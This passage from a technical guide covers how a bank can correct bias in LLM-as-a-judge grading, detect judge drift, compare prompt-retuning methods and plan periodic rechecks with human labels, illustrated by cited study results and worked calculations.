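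*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions 4.8 points more accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
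|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| First formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| First formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, and it exaggerated the lead. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equal, using the same judge error rates for both again produced a false lead for Qwen, although the judge's measured quality didn't differ significantly between the models. The bank should therefore label replies from both versions, and even then treat a small difference with suspicion.

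Good agreement doesn't remove the need for a correction. Arawjo averaged six judges' scores for 860 student essays on four topics. The average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, but a standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for all the essays showed none (p = 0.47). A correction using 30 human labels per topic removed the false result (p = 0.31).

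### Judge drift

A fixed judge can also start to agree less with people when the material it grades changes, which Kleinkop and colleagues call judge drift in *PromptOps*. They tested whether repeated retuning could restore agreement.

The data came from 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5. In each run, a judge graded a stream of 500 conversation turns, and a program retuned the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In the drift tests, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214.

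The study used five ways of retuning, alone or in combination: GEPA, SIMBA, rewriting only the rubric, and two methods of searching for the best worked examples. One of those methods makes small random changes to the set of examples, and the other uses earlier results to predict which examples will help. These are the average gaps between the judge's scores and people's (medians of three runs), for GPT-5.4-nano on streams that began with mostly low scores:

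| Retuning method | Just before the change | Just after | After the next retuning | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GEPA | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Example search | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| GEPA, then example search | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SIMBA, then rubric | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The columns cover different conversations, so some of the change from left to right may reflect how hard those conversations were to grade. Across both judge models and all three kinds of stream, each of the 12 setups had a lower median error than the original prompt by the end, but most had not regained the full advantage they had before the change.

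The first retuning after the change sometimes increased the error. On another kind of stream, rewriting the rubric raised it from 1.10 to 1.33, more than twice the original prompt's error, before it fell to 0.44. A likely reason is that half of the examples used for this retuning, and all of those used to choose between the new prompts, came from before the change. A team whose inputs have changed should tune and validate on examples from after the change.

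Retuning when errors rose usually worked better than retuning on a schedule. The most responsive trigger checked the last 20 scores and retuned if the average error reached 0.4. It reduced the rubric method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. GEPA's error fell to 0.49 from either 0.55 or 0.59, as the paper gives both figures for the scheduled version. This trigger also retuned most often, which costs more.

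No method was best for both judge models. With the other judge, Gemma 4, a medium-sized SIMBA search had the lowest overall error on these streams (0.51).

The feedback was also idealised, because the program received the average of three human scores immediately after every turn. No bank would have this for its customers' conversations. Real feedback would be sparse, late and sometimes wrong, and an error trigger based on 20 such scores could easily react to noise.

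### A routine for rechecking

The bank should recheck its judge after any change that could affect the judge's mistakes. The type of change determines which labels the bank can reuse.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings | Run the new judge on the existing labelled replies, then confirm the result on fresh ones |
| The assistant, or the product it serves | Label replies from the new version and measure the judge's error rates again |
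| The rubric | Relabel the affected replies before testing the judge |
| The kinds of message customers send | Label replies to the new kinds of message and report their results separately |
| Nothing obvious | Check a random sample every few months, or sooner if the FAIL rate jumps |

Providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. The bank can detect this without new labels by running the judge on the same 100 old replies each month. If many more grades change than usual between runs, the judge has changed. If the grades on the old replies stay the same but the monthly FAIL rate jumps, the assistant or its customers have probably changed.

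For a routine check, 200 fresh labels are a reasonable number. The bank will learn more if it doesn't draw them all from one random sample:

1. Randomly choose 50 of the replies the judge failed and 150 of those it passed.
2. Mix them together and have staff label them without seeing the judge's grades.
3. Multiply the share of bad replies in each group by that group's share of the month's replies, and add the results.

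Suppose staff find 22 bad replies among the 50 that the judge failed and 5 among the 150 that it passed. The judge failed 16% of the month's replies and passed 84%, so the estimated FAIL rate is 0.16 × 22/50 + 0.84 × 5/150, or about 10%. The margin is about 3.3 points, slightly narrower than the PPI++ margin with 200 random labels.

Based on the same labels, the judge's recall is about 72%, but this figure is much less certain because it depends on the five missed replies. The margin of error on that count alone means recall could be anywhere from 53% to 85%. If the bank needs to know whether recall has fallen below its target, it has to find more bad replies, as it did for the first held-out set.

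If the bank has less time, it could label fewer replies. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random labels for each version being compared and gives no corrected results for fewer than 15. Thirty labels can reveal a serious failure, but they can't confirm that a judge still meets a target of 80% recall.

The bank should report the correction along with the result, for example: "The judge failed 16% of replies. From 200 human labels, we estimate that 10% were bad (95% interval 7% to 13%)." Fiedler and Arawjo also recommend reporting the judge's measured quality and how the team chose the labelled items. The bank should also record the judge's exact version and prompt so that somebody can repeat the check.

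The bank can't use the same held-out set for every recheck, because the set becomes less reliable with reuse. Arawjo warns that even informal prompt changes based on the set's labels make a later correction underestimate the judge's errors.

Suppose the bank tunes its judge on the held-out replies until it catches 90% of the bad ones and fails 2% of the good ones, but on new replies it still catches 70% of the bad ones and fails 10% of the good ones. If 10% of new replies are bad, the judge would fail 16% of all new replies. The formula would correct that to (0.16 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 15.9%, which removes almost none of the error.

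Held-out replies also go out of date as the assistant and its customers change. After the bank uses a held-out set to make a decision, it can move those replies into the tuning set and label new ones for the next test. It should also mix a few old replies into each new batch, because a judge may appear to have drifted when the labellers' standard has changed instead.
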